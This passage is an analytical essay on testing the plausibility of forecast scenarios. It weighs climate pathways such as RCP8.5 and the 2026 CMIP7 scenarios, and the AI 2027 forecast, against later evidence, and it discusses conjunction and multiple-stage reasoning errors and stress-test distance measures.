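AI 2027 projected more revenue than OpenAI did because it assumed that AI would be doing most of programmers' work by then. If OpenAI's planners had assumed more ordinary progress, their forecast would have been lower whether or not the scenario was right, so the gap would be almost no evidence against it. If they had considered AI that capable and still expected less revenue, the gap would be much better evidence. To tell which was the case, the critic needed to know what OpenAI's forecast assumed, and outsiders rarely know that.

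In late September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. This run rate is roughly the current month's revenue from continuing customers multiplied by 12, so it will exceed the year's actual revenue if the company is growing. Even so, it is more than twice what OpenAI had expected for all of 2026. The figure needs some caution because a mid-August report had put the run rate at just over $40 billion. Growth of that size in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two reports may have measured different things.

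To earn $140 billion in 2027 from a run rate of $70 billion at the end of September 2026, OpenAI would have to keep multiplying its revenue by about 2.4 each year. If the run rate was actually $40 billion in mid-August, revenue would have to grow almost fourfold each year. If revenue instead grew 50 per cent a year from the $70 billion run rate, OpenAI would earn about $96 billion in 2027.

If the new figure is roughly right, OpenAI's early 2025 forecast was too low to serve as an upper limit on its revenue, and a critic can no longer call $140 billion implausible just because it exceeds that forecast. Revenue of $140 billion could still prove too high an estimate, but the critic would have to argue that from something else, such as the number of customers left to win or the price they will pay.

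Reaching $140 billion would also only modestly support the rest of AI 2027. A company could earn that much by selling useful assistants that never automate research. It could also automate its research before most customers had paid for anything similar. The scenario depends on the revenue figure only if the company needs the money to pay for its computers and couldn't raise it from investors.

### A projection withdrawn and restored

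Critics of climate scenarios often use the International Energy Agency's projections as the official view. For years the agency published two projections of where the world was heading. As Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie (2022) explain in *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2 °C and 3 °C*, the Current Policies Scenario assumed no policies beyond those already enacted. The Stated Policies Scenario also included policies governments had pledged, carried out to varying degrees, so its emissions were somewhat lower.

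The agency dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020. Pielke and colleagues say it did so because a future with no new climate policies was implausible. This left the Stated Policies Scenario as the usual benchmark. They used it too, and acknowledged that their results depended on its accuracy.

In November 2025 the International Energy Agency brought back its Current Policies Scenario. It described the scenario as a snapshot of policies already in place, combined with a cautious view of how fast new energy technologies would spread, and said that none of its scenarios was a forecast. The American government had been pressing for changes, and in July the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had told Bloomberg that the United States would reform the agency or leave it. The timing makes it hard to know how much the scenario's return reflects new evidence about energy, though political pressure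 doesn't make a projection wrong.

The agency may publish an unlikely scenario because its members find it useful, so publication is weak evidence that the scenario will come true. The agency's decision to drop one was better evidence, because the reason it gave was a judgment about plausibility. Now that the scenario is back in the agency's reports, anyone who cited that judgment has to defend it on other grounds. They could point out that governments have added climate policies in most years, though governments also repeal them, as the United States did in 2025 with much of its support for clean energy. Even the Current Policies Scenario therefore isn't an upper limit.

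A critic who used the Stated Policies Scenario as a benchmark can check the objection by repeating the comparison with the Current Policies Scenario. In the agency's 2025 figures, warming by 2100 reaches about 2.5°C under Stated Policies and 2.9°C under Current Policies. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C, far above both, so the choice of benchmark doesn't affect the objection that it is too high. The medium scenario in the new climate set leads to about 2.8°C, which is above Stated Policies but slightly below Current Policies, so whether the official projection is lower depends on which one the critic picks.

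The two benchmarks also come from one agency and share much of their modelling, so a scenario that exceeds both has not failed two independent tests. The agency has repeatedly underestimated solar power, which could make both benchmarks too high. A forecast from someone with a different method and a good record on energy demand would add more evidence than another scenario from the same agency.

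## Check the scenario against what has happened since

By October 2026 a critic could compare RCP8.5 with about fifteen years of real emissions and AI 2027 with about eighteen months of real AI progress. Events are better evidence than forecasts of them, but early events are often weak evidence about a scenario's later course. About two-thirds of RCP8.5's coal emissions come after 2050, and the greatest changes in AI 2027 come in its last nine months, so each scenario differs least from milder ones in the years that can be checked.

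### How soon a gap counts

Suppose one scenario has emissions growing by 2 per cent a year and another by 1 per cent, from the same starting point. After five years the two scenarios are 5 per cent apart. A recession can change emissions by that much in a single year, as the pandemic did in 2020. If actual emissions match the slower scenario after five years, the faster one could still be right about the long run.

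How much the gap counts depends on its size, d, compared with the typical size of ordinary ups and downs, σ. If those ups and downs follow a bell curve and emissions land exactly on the slower path, the likelihood ratio for the faster scenario is

e^(−d²/2σ²)

With σ at 5 per cent, the ratio changes as follows.

| Years since the start | Gap between the paths | Likelihood ratio for the faster scenario |
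|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1/1.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 1/9 |
| 15 | 16% | 1/160 |
| 20 | 22% | 1/13,000 |

Five years of data barely count against the faster scenario, while ten would lower a 10 per cent probability to a little over 1 per cent. The last two figures are too strong to take literally, because a slump can last for years and growth can pick up again. But the ratio falls much faster than the gap grows, so waiting a few more years can make a weak test much stronger.

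A scenario that depends on an early change can fail much sooner. SSP1-1.9, the lowest of the main pathways in the previous set of climate scenarios, assumed emissions would fall rapidly from 2020, but they didn't. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that SSP1-1.9 allowed only about 110 billion tonnes of net carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, less than three years of emissions at today's rate. Its replacement allows 310 billion tonnes.

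The new climate scenarios will take longer to tell apart because Van Vuuren and colleagues matched them all to observed emissions for 2023 and asked modellers to stay close to current trends through 2025. They expect the differences to stay fairly small until 2030, so a critic who says in 2028 that the world is "on track" for one of them will probably be reading too much into the data.

A gap is also harder to interpret if the scenario's conditions didn't hold. RCP8.5 assumes no climate policy, but governments adopted climate policies. Some of the shortfall in emissions may therefore be due to those policies, and only the rest is evidence against the scenario's assumptions about coal, income and technology.

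### A pass-or-fail test for emissions

In 2022 Pielke and colleagues tested scenarios from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report and the newer SSP set by comparing each one's growth rate for carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry with a benchmark. A scenario passed the strict version of the test if its growth rate was within 0.1 percentage points a year of the benchmark, and the looser version if it was within 0.3. An error of 0.3 points a year puts emissions about 5 per cent off after 15 years and about 35 per cent off after a century.

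One benchmark was observed emissions from 2005 to 2020. The other extended those observations to 2050 using the International Energy Agency's 2021 Stated Policies Scenario. The table gives the results for the 1,059 Fifth Assessment scenarios with enough data, and its last column also covers the SSP scenarios.

| Benchmark | Pass within 0.1 points | Pass within 0.3 points | Highest emissions in 2100 among those that pass |
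|---|---|---|---|
| Observations, 2005–2020 | 64 (6%) | 243 (22.9%) | about 60–80 billion tonnes |
| Observations and projection, 2005–2050 | 26 (2.4%) | 85 (8%) | just under 40 billion tonnes |

SSP5-8.5, with emissions of more than 120 billion tonnes in 2100, is far above the ceiling on either benchmark. But observations alone still allowed scenarios in which emissions roughly double by 2100, and these were excluded only when the projection was added. Thirty of the 45 years in the longer benchmark had not happened yet, so excluding those scenarios relies on a forecast, with the weaknesses of any forecast from a single agency.

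In the analysis by Pielke and colleagues, all the scenarios that passed the longer test within either tolerance led to 2–3°C of warming, but a small number that passed on observations alone went above 3°C. They write that excluding warming above 3°C depends on the agency's projection being accurate, and specifically on emissions at most levelling off over the coming decades. If emissions fell more slowly than projected, the hotter scenarios would become plausible again. They also note that the agency had been revising its projections downwards, which would make their 3°C ceiling too high.

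The result also depends on the final year of observations. Emissions fell by about 5 per cent in 2020. Spread over the 15 years since 2005, that drop lowers the average growth rate by about a third of a percentage point a year, which is more than the looser tolerance. When Pielke and colleagues reran the test with observations ending in 2019, the ceiling rose from about 60–80 billion tonnes to about 70–100 billion.

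They also consider whether events could return to a scenario after diverging from it. They argue that for the scenario's 2100 level to prove right, it would have to err in the opposite direction later, and the world would then have followed a different scenario. They are right about the exact path, but that matters less to someone planning a sea wall, who needs to know how hot the world could get by any path.

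The test also fails about 77 per cent of the Fifth Assessment scenarios after only 15 years, which makes it a strict standard for plausibility. Pielke and colleagues don't attach probabilities to the scenarios, so failing the test doesn't show that a scenario has a negligible probability. A scenario that passes is close to the recent trend and to one agency's expectations, which is nearer to what most people mean by "probable" than by "plausible".

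Pielke later applied the test to the new climate scenarios in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, and High failed. Yet *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (Pielke, 2026) describes that scenario's energy mix in 2100 as "highly unlikely but plausible". Both judgements are reasonable, but they must rest on different definitions of "plausible".

The updated test used observations to 2025 and the scenario library of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. The choice of benchmark still had a large effect. With the same observed emissions, scenarios that matched the International Energy Agency's 2025 Stated Policies projection had a median warming of 2.1°C, while those that matched its 2025 Current Policies projection had a median of 2.7°C.

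### The right total for the wrong reasons

A scenario can match emissions because its errors cancel. Analysts look for this with the Kaya identity, which splits emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO₂ per unit of energy

If a scenario has income per person growing half a percentage point a year too fast and energy per unit of income falling half a percentage point a year too fast, the errors cancel and its emissions will be right, but only for as long as both errors last. In Pielke's updated test, 76 scenarios matched the Stated Policies benchmark on total emissions. Only 12 of them also matched it on all four factors within the looser tolerance, and none did within the strict one.

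A defence of RCP8.5 had the same problem. In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) pointed out that total emissions in the scenario were within 1 per cent of the actual total so far. They also found that RCP8.5 was the best match of the four pathways up to mid-century under current and stated policies. They went further and called the scenario's emission levels in 2100 "highly plausible".

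Hausfather and Peters replied that RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 better matched emissions from fossil fuels. RCP8.5 had too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and too little from deforestation and other land-use changes, and the two errors cancelled out. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy answered in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* that a climate model needs the total amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, whatever its source, and that errors in the scenario's social and economic assumptions are irrelevant for this purpose.

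That answer works for simulating the climate of 2040, but it doesn't support the claim about 2100. Emissions in the second half of the century depend on how much coal people burn. A scenario that already has too much fossil fuel use is a poor guide to that, even if an error about forests offsets the excess for a while.

Scenarios also diverge more slowly in cumulative totals than in annual emissions. In the example with growth of 2 and 1 per cent, annual emissions differ by 16 per cent after 15 years, but the totals for those years differ by only about 8 per cent because they include the early years, when the paths were close. The cumulative total is the right quantity for estimating warming, but it distinguishes poorly between scenarios, so a match to within 1 per cent is weaker evidence for a scenario than it sounds.

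### The retirement of SSP5-8.5

Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 from the plausible range in April 2026. They gave their reasons in one sentence, which lists the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The only source they cite there is Hausfather and Peters's 2020 comment in *Nature*.

This is a weak basis for such an influential decision. A comment from 2020 can't document emissions over the next five years. Its main argument was against presenting the worst case as the most likely one, though Hausfather and colleagues recall that it also included the argument that outcomes like RCP8.5 became less plausible with every year of cheaper clean energy and level coal use. Elsewhere in their paper, Van Vuuren and colleagues cite critics of the extreme scenarios, including Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, but don't say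 which of the critics' arguments they accept.

The weak citation undercuts the case they made for retiring the scenario, but it gives no reason to think such high emissions are plausible, and better evidence was available. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* compares SSP5-8.5 with a large set of probabilistic projections from Resources for the Future, an American research institute. In those projections, emissions in 2100 had a 95 per cent chance of being at least 53 billion tonnes below SSP5-8.5. The chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5 was well below 1 per cent, whether measured by carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, all greenhouse gas emissions in 2100 or cumulative carbon dioxide emissions.

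These figures depend on the judgements behind the projections, but they at least show how low a probability "implausible" might mean. A planner with a threshold of 1 per cent could act on them, but one with a threshold of 0.1 per cent would want to know how far below 1 per cent the estimate lies.

### Implausible from the start, or only now?

The retirement started a second dispute, about when the scenario became implausible. Van Vuuren told *The Australian* that it had "become implausible", which implies that it was once plausible. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on the physical science, took the retirement as a sign that climate policies reduce warming. Pielke replies that RCP8.5 was never plausible, and that scientists who credit climate policy are protecting their own reputations.

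He compares them to a father whose son grows a foot in four years. The father calculates that the boy will be nine feet tall at 28, makes sure he eats and sleeps well, and takes credit when the boy stops growing at six foot two. The comparison makes the logic clear but exaggerates the certainty. We have growth records for millions of boys, none of whom reached nine feet, but nobody in 2011 had a comparable record of how energy systems develop over a century.

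Pielke holds that plausibility depends on the theory and evidence available when someone creates a scenario. This is a good rule for judging whether the scenario's writers did their work well, but it rules out some of his own evidence. He points out that coal's share of world energy began to fall around 2013, but RCP8.5 came out in 2011.

Other evidence does qualify. The cost of solar panels, for example, had been falling for decades, and RCP8.5 required that decline to slow. The modellers could also have consulted Jesse Ausubel, an American environmental researcher who in 1995 had criticised an IPCC scenario for halting and reversing a long decline in the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. But global emissions had risen by 30 per cent in the decade before RCP8.5, and the IPCC reported in 2014 that growth in coal use had reversed the decline Ausubel relied on. The scenario's coal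 use was already improbable in 2011, but the case for calling its probability negligible was weaker than it is now.

Hausfather and colleagues accept that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been particularly plausible, even in 2011, but they think a doubling was possible, and they consider it progress that the world is no longer heading there. They also argue that policy and technology can't be cleanly separated. American government research helped to develop solar power in the 1970s, and German and Japanese subsidies later lowered its cost, followed by heavy Chinese investment. Policy therefore contributed to the long trend in solar costs that Pielke cites. Whether a scenario with no *climate* policy should have included a continuation of that trend depends on whether its writers counted industrial subsidies as climate policy, which is unclear from RCP8.5's label.

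The two sides can disagree about whether RCP8.5's emissions were plausible in 2011 and still agree that they are implausible in 2026. Suppose the threshold for implausibility is 0.5 per cent and the evidence since 2011 has a likelihood ratio of 1/20. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave the emissions a 5 per cent chance in 2011 would now give them about 0.3 per cent, and would say the scenario has become implausible since then. Someone who started at 0.3 per cent would say it was always implausible. This disagreement affects how we judge the modellers and their critics, but it doesn't matter to a researcher choosing a scenario today.

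The dispute also doesn't settle how much credit climate policy deserves, because policy could have lowered expected emissions a great deal even if the most extreme scenario was never plausible. Hausfather and colleagues measure policy's effect from the average baseline, and they support that starting point with two estimates of about 3.5°C of warming, both made before the 2015 Paris Agreement. One came from Climate Action Tracker, which assesses countries' policies and has since lowered its estimate of warming under current policies from 3.6°C to 2.6°C.

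### The scenarios of September 2026

ScenarioMIP released the emissions data for the final scenarios on 1 September 2026. Hausfather ran these scenarios and their predecessors through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | CO₂ in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Total CO₂ 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (retired) | 126 | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
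| Medium | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Very low | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C |

The warming figures are medians. The High scenario has half the total emissions of SSP5-8.5, and this is the first time in four generations of climate modelling that the top of the range has fallen. Warming in the Medium scenario is slightly above the 2.8°C in the April draft and now matches the warming in the International Energy Agency's Current Policies Scenario.

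The High scenario is too new to check against events, so a critic has to test it in other ways. Pielke compares it with past rates of change. Its coal use in 2100 is 1.5 times the 2025 level, which he accepts as plausible. He objects more to its slow technical progress. Since 1900, the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy has fallen by about 0.40 per cent a year. In High, it falls at that rate until 2050 and then starts to rise, for no reason that he can find.

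The strength of this objection depends on the period chosen for comparison, as with coal growth in RCP8.5. By Pielke's own figures, carbon per unit of energy has fallen by only 0.21 per cent a year since 1990. In 2100 it would be about 27 per cent higher in High than if the rate of decline since 1900 continued, but only about 7 per cent higher than if the rate since 1990 continued. Pielke has a better case against another assumption, that the world's energy efficiency will improve only half as fast as it has been improving. He says the scenario's designers don't justify it.

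By Pielke's count, cumulative emissions in High, the scenario at the top of the range, also fell by about a fifth between the draft and the final version. A few months of new data can't explain a change of that size, so much of it probably comes from the modellers' choices. "As high as plausible" is a rough boundary, and a scenario slightly above it isn't much less likely than one slightly below.

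An outcome can remain possible even after the emission level once associated with it has been judged implausible. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. In Hausfather's runs, the central 90 per cent of results for the High scenario ranges from 2.6°C to 4.4°C, and the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 is around 60 per cent. Someone who used RCP8.5 to study a world 4°C warmer therefore assumed implausible emissions, but that much warming is still possible.

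### AI 2027 after eighteen months

AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, and found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace on the measures it could quantify. At that pace, a year brings about eight months of the scenario's progress. The group later put the figure nearer 75 per cent. Authors who grade their own work may choose lenient measures, though in this case they reported that progress was slower than in their scenario.

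If the pace stayed constant from April 2025, when the scenario came out, its main dates would move as follows.

| Milestone | In AI 2027 | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than the best programmers | March 2027 | late 2027 | early 2028 |
| AI far beyond human ability | end of 2027 | late 2028 | mid-2029 |

The pace might not stay constant, because in the scenario AI speeds up AI research and each gain makes the next one come sooner. A small shortfall in this speed-up would therefore grow into a longer delay, while a shortfall elsewhere, such as in how quickly ordinary firms adopt AI, might not delay the later events at all. An average over many measures hides this difference, so it is better to separately grade the assumptions that the later events depend on.

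AI's speed-up of algorithmic progress looks closer to the scenario's schedule. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, then twice as fast, and three times as fast by January 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, which implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.8 times. The comparison is loose because METR's range was wide and the two quantities are defined differently. Still, it suggests that a grade of 65 or 75 per cent could understate how closely events are following the scenario's central mechanism.

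Time horizons should give a cleaner test, since the timelines model used a specific curve for them. The next table shows how many times longer the horizon would be after a given number of months. The accelerating curve comes from the timelines model, and seven months is METR's long-run doubling time.

| Months since the start | Accelerating | Steady, 4.5 months | Steady, 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
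| 6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 29 | 16 | 5.9 |
| 24 | 150 | 40 | 11 |

After a year, the accelerating curve is only about 20 per cent above the steady curve with the same first doubling, but it reaches superhuman coders about three years earlier if nothing else speeds up progress. A good measurement could tell the curves apart after 18 months, and after two years the difference would be easy to see.

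The measurements have not been good enough. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour for tasks completed with 50 per cent success. A year later, its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 98 hours, and a correction then lowered the central figure to about 12. Growth over the year could therefore have been anything from sixfold to nearly a hundredfold. That counts against the slowest curve but fits both of the others. (The timelines model used horizons at 80 per cent success, which need not grow at the same rate.)

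In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. After two years, the accelerating curve gives a horizon of about 38 hours at 80 per cent success and the steady one gives 10. The data therefore become unreliable just as the curves separate, and far short of the 20,000 hours Lifland requires for a superhuman coder. Unless METR adds much longer tasks, more measurements will do little to settle the shape of the curve.

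### What falling behind refutes

Progress at 65 per cent of the predicted pace is good evidence against the scenario's exact timetable, but much weaker evidence against the claim that superhuman coders could arrive by the end of 2027. Suppose someone gave that claim a 30 per cent chance in mid-2025, within the range that Lifland's model then produced. Suppose also that a year this slow was three times as likely if the claim was false as if it was true. Their estimate would fall to about 12 per cent, which is still a serious possibility. It should then rise or fall with later evidence, such as METR's estimate of research speed.

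A slow year is even weaker evidence about what happens after such systems exist. Their goals could drift from what their makers intended, and governments could race, as the scenario describes, in either 2027 or 2032. Critics of those parts of the scenario need evidence about how AI systems behave and how governments compete, and defenders can't cite a fast year as support for them either.

The timelines forecast also assumed no deliberate slowdown by companies or governments. If a slowdown happens and the forecast turns out too early, the miss doesn't test the forecast, just as low emissions under climate policy don't fully test a scenario that assumed no such policy. Defenders could abuse this by calling any delay deliberate, so they should say in advance which events would count as a slowdown and roughly how many months of delay they would attribute to each.

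If a scenario is merely running slow, its revised date should also stay the same each time it is recalculated. At a constant 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI better than the best programmers arrives in early 2028, whether the calculation is made in 2026 or 2027. If the expected date moves back with each grading, the pace is falling, and "the same story, a little later" no longer describes the evidence. If no such systems exist by the end of 2028, the pace will have been at most about 52 per cent. Before that evidence comes in, defenders who accept the constant-pace reading can name the pace at which they would abandon it.

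## Combine the objections without counting them twice

A critic who has several objections to a scenario and a probability for each of its assumptions must combine those probabilities to judge the whole scenario. Multiplying them is correct only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### Why detail misleads

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Every future with both an earthquake and a flood is also a future with a flood. The rule holds whether or not the events are related, so adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable.

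Added detail can still make a scenario seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the two events together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them.

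Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. An invasion of Poland would have made a suspension of relations much more likely, and that higher probability raises people's estimate for the pair. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the participants can't have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one of the two statements.

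The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. If 0.47 per cent was about right for the invasion and suspension together, the other group should have given at least that figure for the suspension alone, and may have failed to think of an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

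### The class of futures to judge

If a scenario contains 30 details, each with a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all 30 come true is about 4 per cent. AI 2027 has far more than 30 details, so its probability as written is tiny. An equally detailed description of last year's events, written a year ahead, would also have had a tiny probability, so this objection alone shows only that the scenario is detailed.

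It makes more sense to judge together all the futures that share the scenario's conclusion, and to count only the assumptions that conclusion depends on. If the conclusion of AI 2027 is that superhuman coders arrive by the end of 2027, the calculation can leave out China's theft of a model, because the coders could arrive without it.

The class has to stay the same throughout the argument. If a defender retreats from "superhuman coders by the end of 2027" to "AI will change the economy", the conclusion becomes much more probable but gives readers much less to prepare for.

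### Six steps at 70 per cent

Suppose a conclusion depends on six steps, and a critic gives each a 70 per cent chance. Multiplying gives 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. For three steps, the full rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each figure must therefore be the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these figures gives the chance of this one route, which equals the chance of the conclusion only if no other route leads there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, coined "multiple-stage fallacy" for calculations that ignore these conditions. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's account of what goes wrong.

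Success at one step is often a reason to expect success at the next. If the six chances, each assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, were 70, 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95 per cent, their product would be 37 per cent instead of 12. If the steps all succeeded or failed together, the chance of all six succeeding would be 70 per cent, the most the conjunction rule allows. Early success can also make a later step less likely. For example, very fast AI progress might alarm governments into stopping a race they would otherwise have joined.

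A second, independent route to the same conclusion raises the total again. If that route has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of the two succeeds is 49 per cent.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look improbable. Twenty steps at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of about 1 per cent. If each step should have been 98 per cent, the combined probability should have been about 67 per cent. A sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more steps.

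A simple check for double counting is to split a step in two. If the whole step has a 70 per cent chance, two equally likely halves must have about 84 per cent each. A critic who gives each half 70 per cent has lowered the chance of the whole step to 49 per cent without learning anything new.

### Trump's six stages

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2 per cent. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) describes the calculation. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each of the six stages he had to pass, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6 per cent. In early January 2016 Silver still gave him only 12 or 13 per cent, according to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016), but Trump won the nomination.

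Yudkowsky objects that a candidate who had survived five stages would probably have had a much better than even chance of surviving the sixth. With an average of 70 per cent at each stage, Trump's chance would have been 12 per cent, more than seven times Silver's figure. Yudkowsky adds that people who know the rule still make this mistake, because imagining that Trump has won five stages changes our expectations less than watching him do it.

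Silver's own explanation, written in May 2016, was that he had turned "subjective odds" into percentages without a statistical model. He thought there was too little data to build a model for such early forecasts, since the present nomination system dates only from 1972. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he also thought the sample of past races was probably too small to justify such a low figure. The rule of three supports this. The two main parties made 22 nominations from 1972 to 2012. Even if all of them were independent cases and none went to a candidate like Trump, the upper bound would be 3/22, or about 14 per cent. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as saying that 10 or 15 per cent would have been entirely appropriate.

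Trump's victory alone can't show that the method was wrong, since events with a 2 per cent chance happen one time in fifty. His victory was six times as likely under a 12 per cent forecast as under a 2 per cent forecast, which is fair evidence against the lower figure. But most of the case against the 2 per cent figure comes from the missing conditional probabilities and the small sample.

### In defence of multiplying

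Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's calculation about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman multiplied together the chances of each thing that had to go right. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

Kaufman replies that a footnote had made all his figures conditional on the earlier steps. He had considered physical revival as an alternative to scanning the brain and simulating it, but gave it less than a 0.1 per cent chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He also denies being a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had set a probability above which he would sign up.

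He accepts that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough. His first version also had so many categories for unnamed problems that they alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure, which he later corrected. He still recommends the method because it makes people think through the steps, which helps them avoid overoptimistic plans. As evidence that it works, he points to businesses that estimate what share of people will get through each stage before a purchase and multiply those shares together.

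That example supports multiplying when there is data for each step. An online shop can count how many visitors put something in a basket and how many of those pay, so its figures are already conditional. Nobody can count how often a frozen brain has been scanned successfully. But a direct guess at the total has no data behind it either, and separate steps at least let a reader see which guess affects the total most. Yudkowsky's points are therefore things to check when multiplying rather than a reason to stop doing it.

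A defender can also inflate a probability by listing routes instead of steps. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this mirror image of the fallacy. Ten independent routes at 10 per cent each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but at 1 per cent each they give under 10 per cent. The two sides can guard against both errors by estimating the chance that the conclusion comes true and, separately, the chance that it doesn't. If the two figures don't add up to 100 per cent, at least one list has distorted its estimate.

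### How far out a combination lies

Banks face a similar problem in stress tests, which estimate their losses in an imagined crisis. The crisis should be severe but plausible. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) warns that a handpicked combination of extremes may be so implausible that it obscures the risk. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009), Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues instead define a region of plausible scenarios and search it for the worst loss.

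They had described the approach a year earlier. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), in *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis of Loan Portfolios*, measure plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between a whole scenario and what we would expect. (A standard deviation is the typical size of a departure from the average.) The distance allows for correlation, meaning the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together. For two assumptions that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, it is

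distance = √[(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

The table uses a correlation of 0.8, which is strong.

| First assumption | Second assumption | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 above average | 2 above average | 2.1 |
| 2 above average | 1.6 above average | 2.0 |
| 2 above average | average | 3.3 |
| 2 above average | 2 below average | 6.3 |

Two high values together are hardly stranger than one, because each makes the other more likely. A high value with a low one is far stranger, like a very tall man with tiny feet. If both quantities follow bell curves, the chance of a combination at least 2.1 away from the average, in any direction, is about 11 per cent, and for 6.3 it is about two in a billion. That last figure is unreliable, because extreme values are often more common than a bell curve implies and correlations can change in a crisis.

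Making one assumption more moderate can make the whole scenario less plausible. In the table, moving the second assumption from 2 to its average raises the distance from 2.1 to 3.3. Breuer and colleagues prove that a scenario that fixes some quantities is most plausible when the others take their expected values given the fixed ones. For the second assumption, that value is 1.6.

Some of RCP8.5's assumptions make others more or less likely. It combines a large population with slow income growth, and these are more plausible together than if they were independent, because poorer countries tend to have higher birth rates. It also combines falling coal costs with static solar costs. If general technical progress lowers both, that pair is less plausible than if the two costs were independent. These are only rough judgements, because the historical record is too short to measure the correlations.

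The distance also can't be read as a probability without accounting for the number of assumptions. A distance of 3 or more has about a 1 per cent chance with two assumptions but a 53 per cent chance with ten, because many small departures add up. Breuer and colleagues set their limit on the distance itself. They point out that the number of factors in a model is partly arbitrary, and that adding irrelevant ones doesn't change the worst loss under this limit.

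### The most plausible route to an outcome

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts with a ruinous loss and looks for the most plausible way it could happen. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) does this by finding the capital-breaching scenario with the smallest distance, then collecting other plausible scenarios that do the same damage. A critic can likewise start with a scenario's conclusion and look for the most plausible ways to reach it.

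Suppose an outcome follows whenever two assumptions' deviations above average add up to at least 4 standard deviations, and their correlation is again 0.8. A scenario could reach that outcome by setting the first assumption at 4 and leaving the second at its average. That combination has a distance of 6.7, so a critic can fairly call it implausible. But setting both assumptions at 2 leads to the same outcome at a distance of only 2.1. If the assumptions follow bell curves, the chance of reaching the outcome by any combination is about 1.8 per cent, more than three times the 0.5 per cent at which the town should build its sea wall.

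People tend to miss this when they reason from stories. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios lead people to favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. It is easy to tell a story in which a careful plan succeeds, but many different small accidents could make it fail.

### Four degrees without RCP8.5

Warming can reach 4°C by more than one route. Hausfather and colleagues took the new medium emissions scenario, which uses far less coal than RCP8.5, and ran it 841 times through a simple climate model, varying how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases and how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. In about 2 per cent of the results, warming in 2100 was 4°C or more.

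They used the April draft. The final version is slightly warmer, so the chance of 4°C is probably a little higher. Hausfather reports that the final medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

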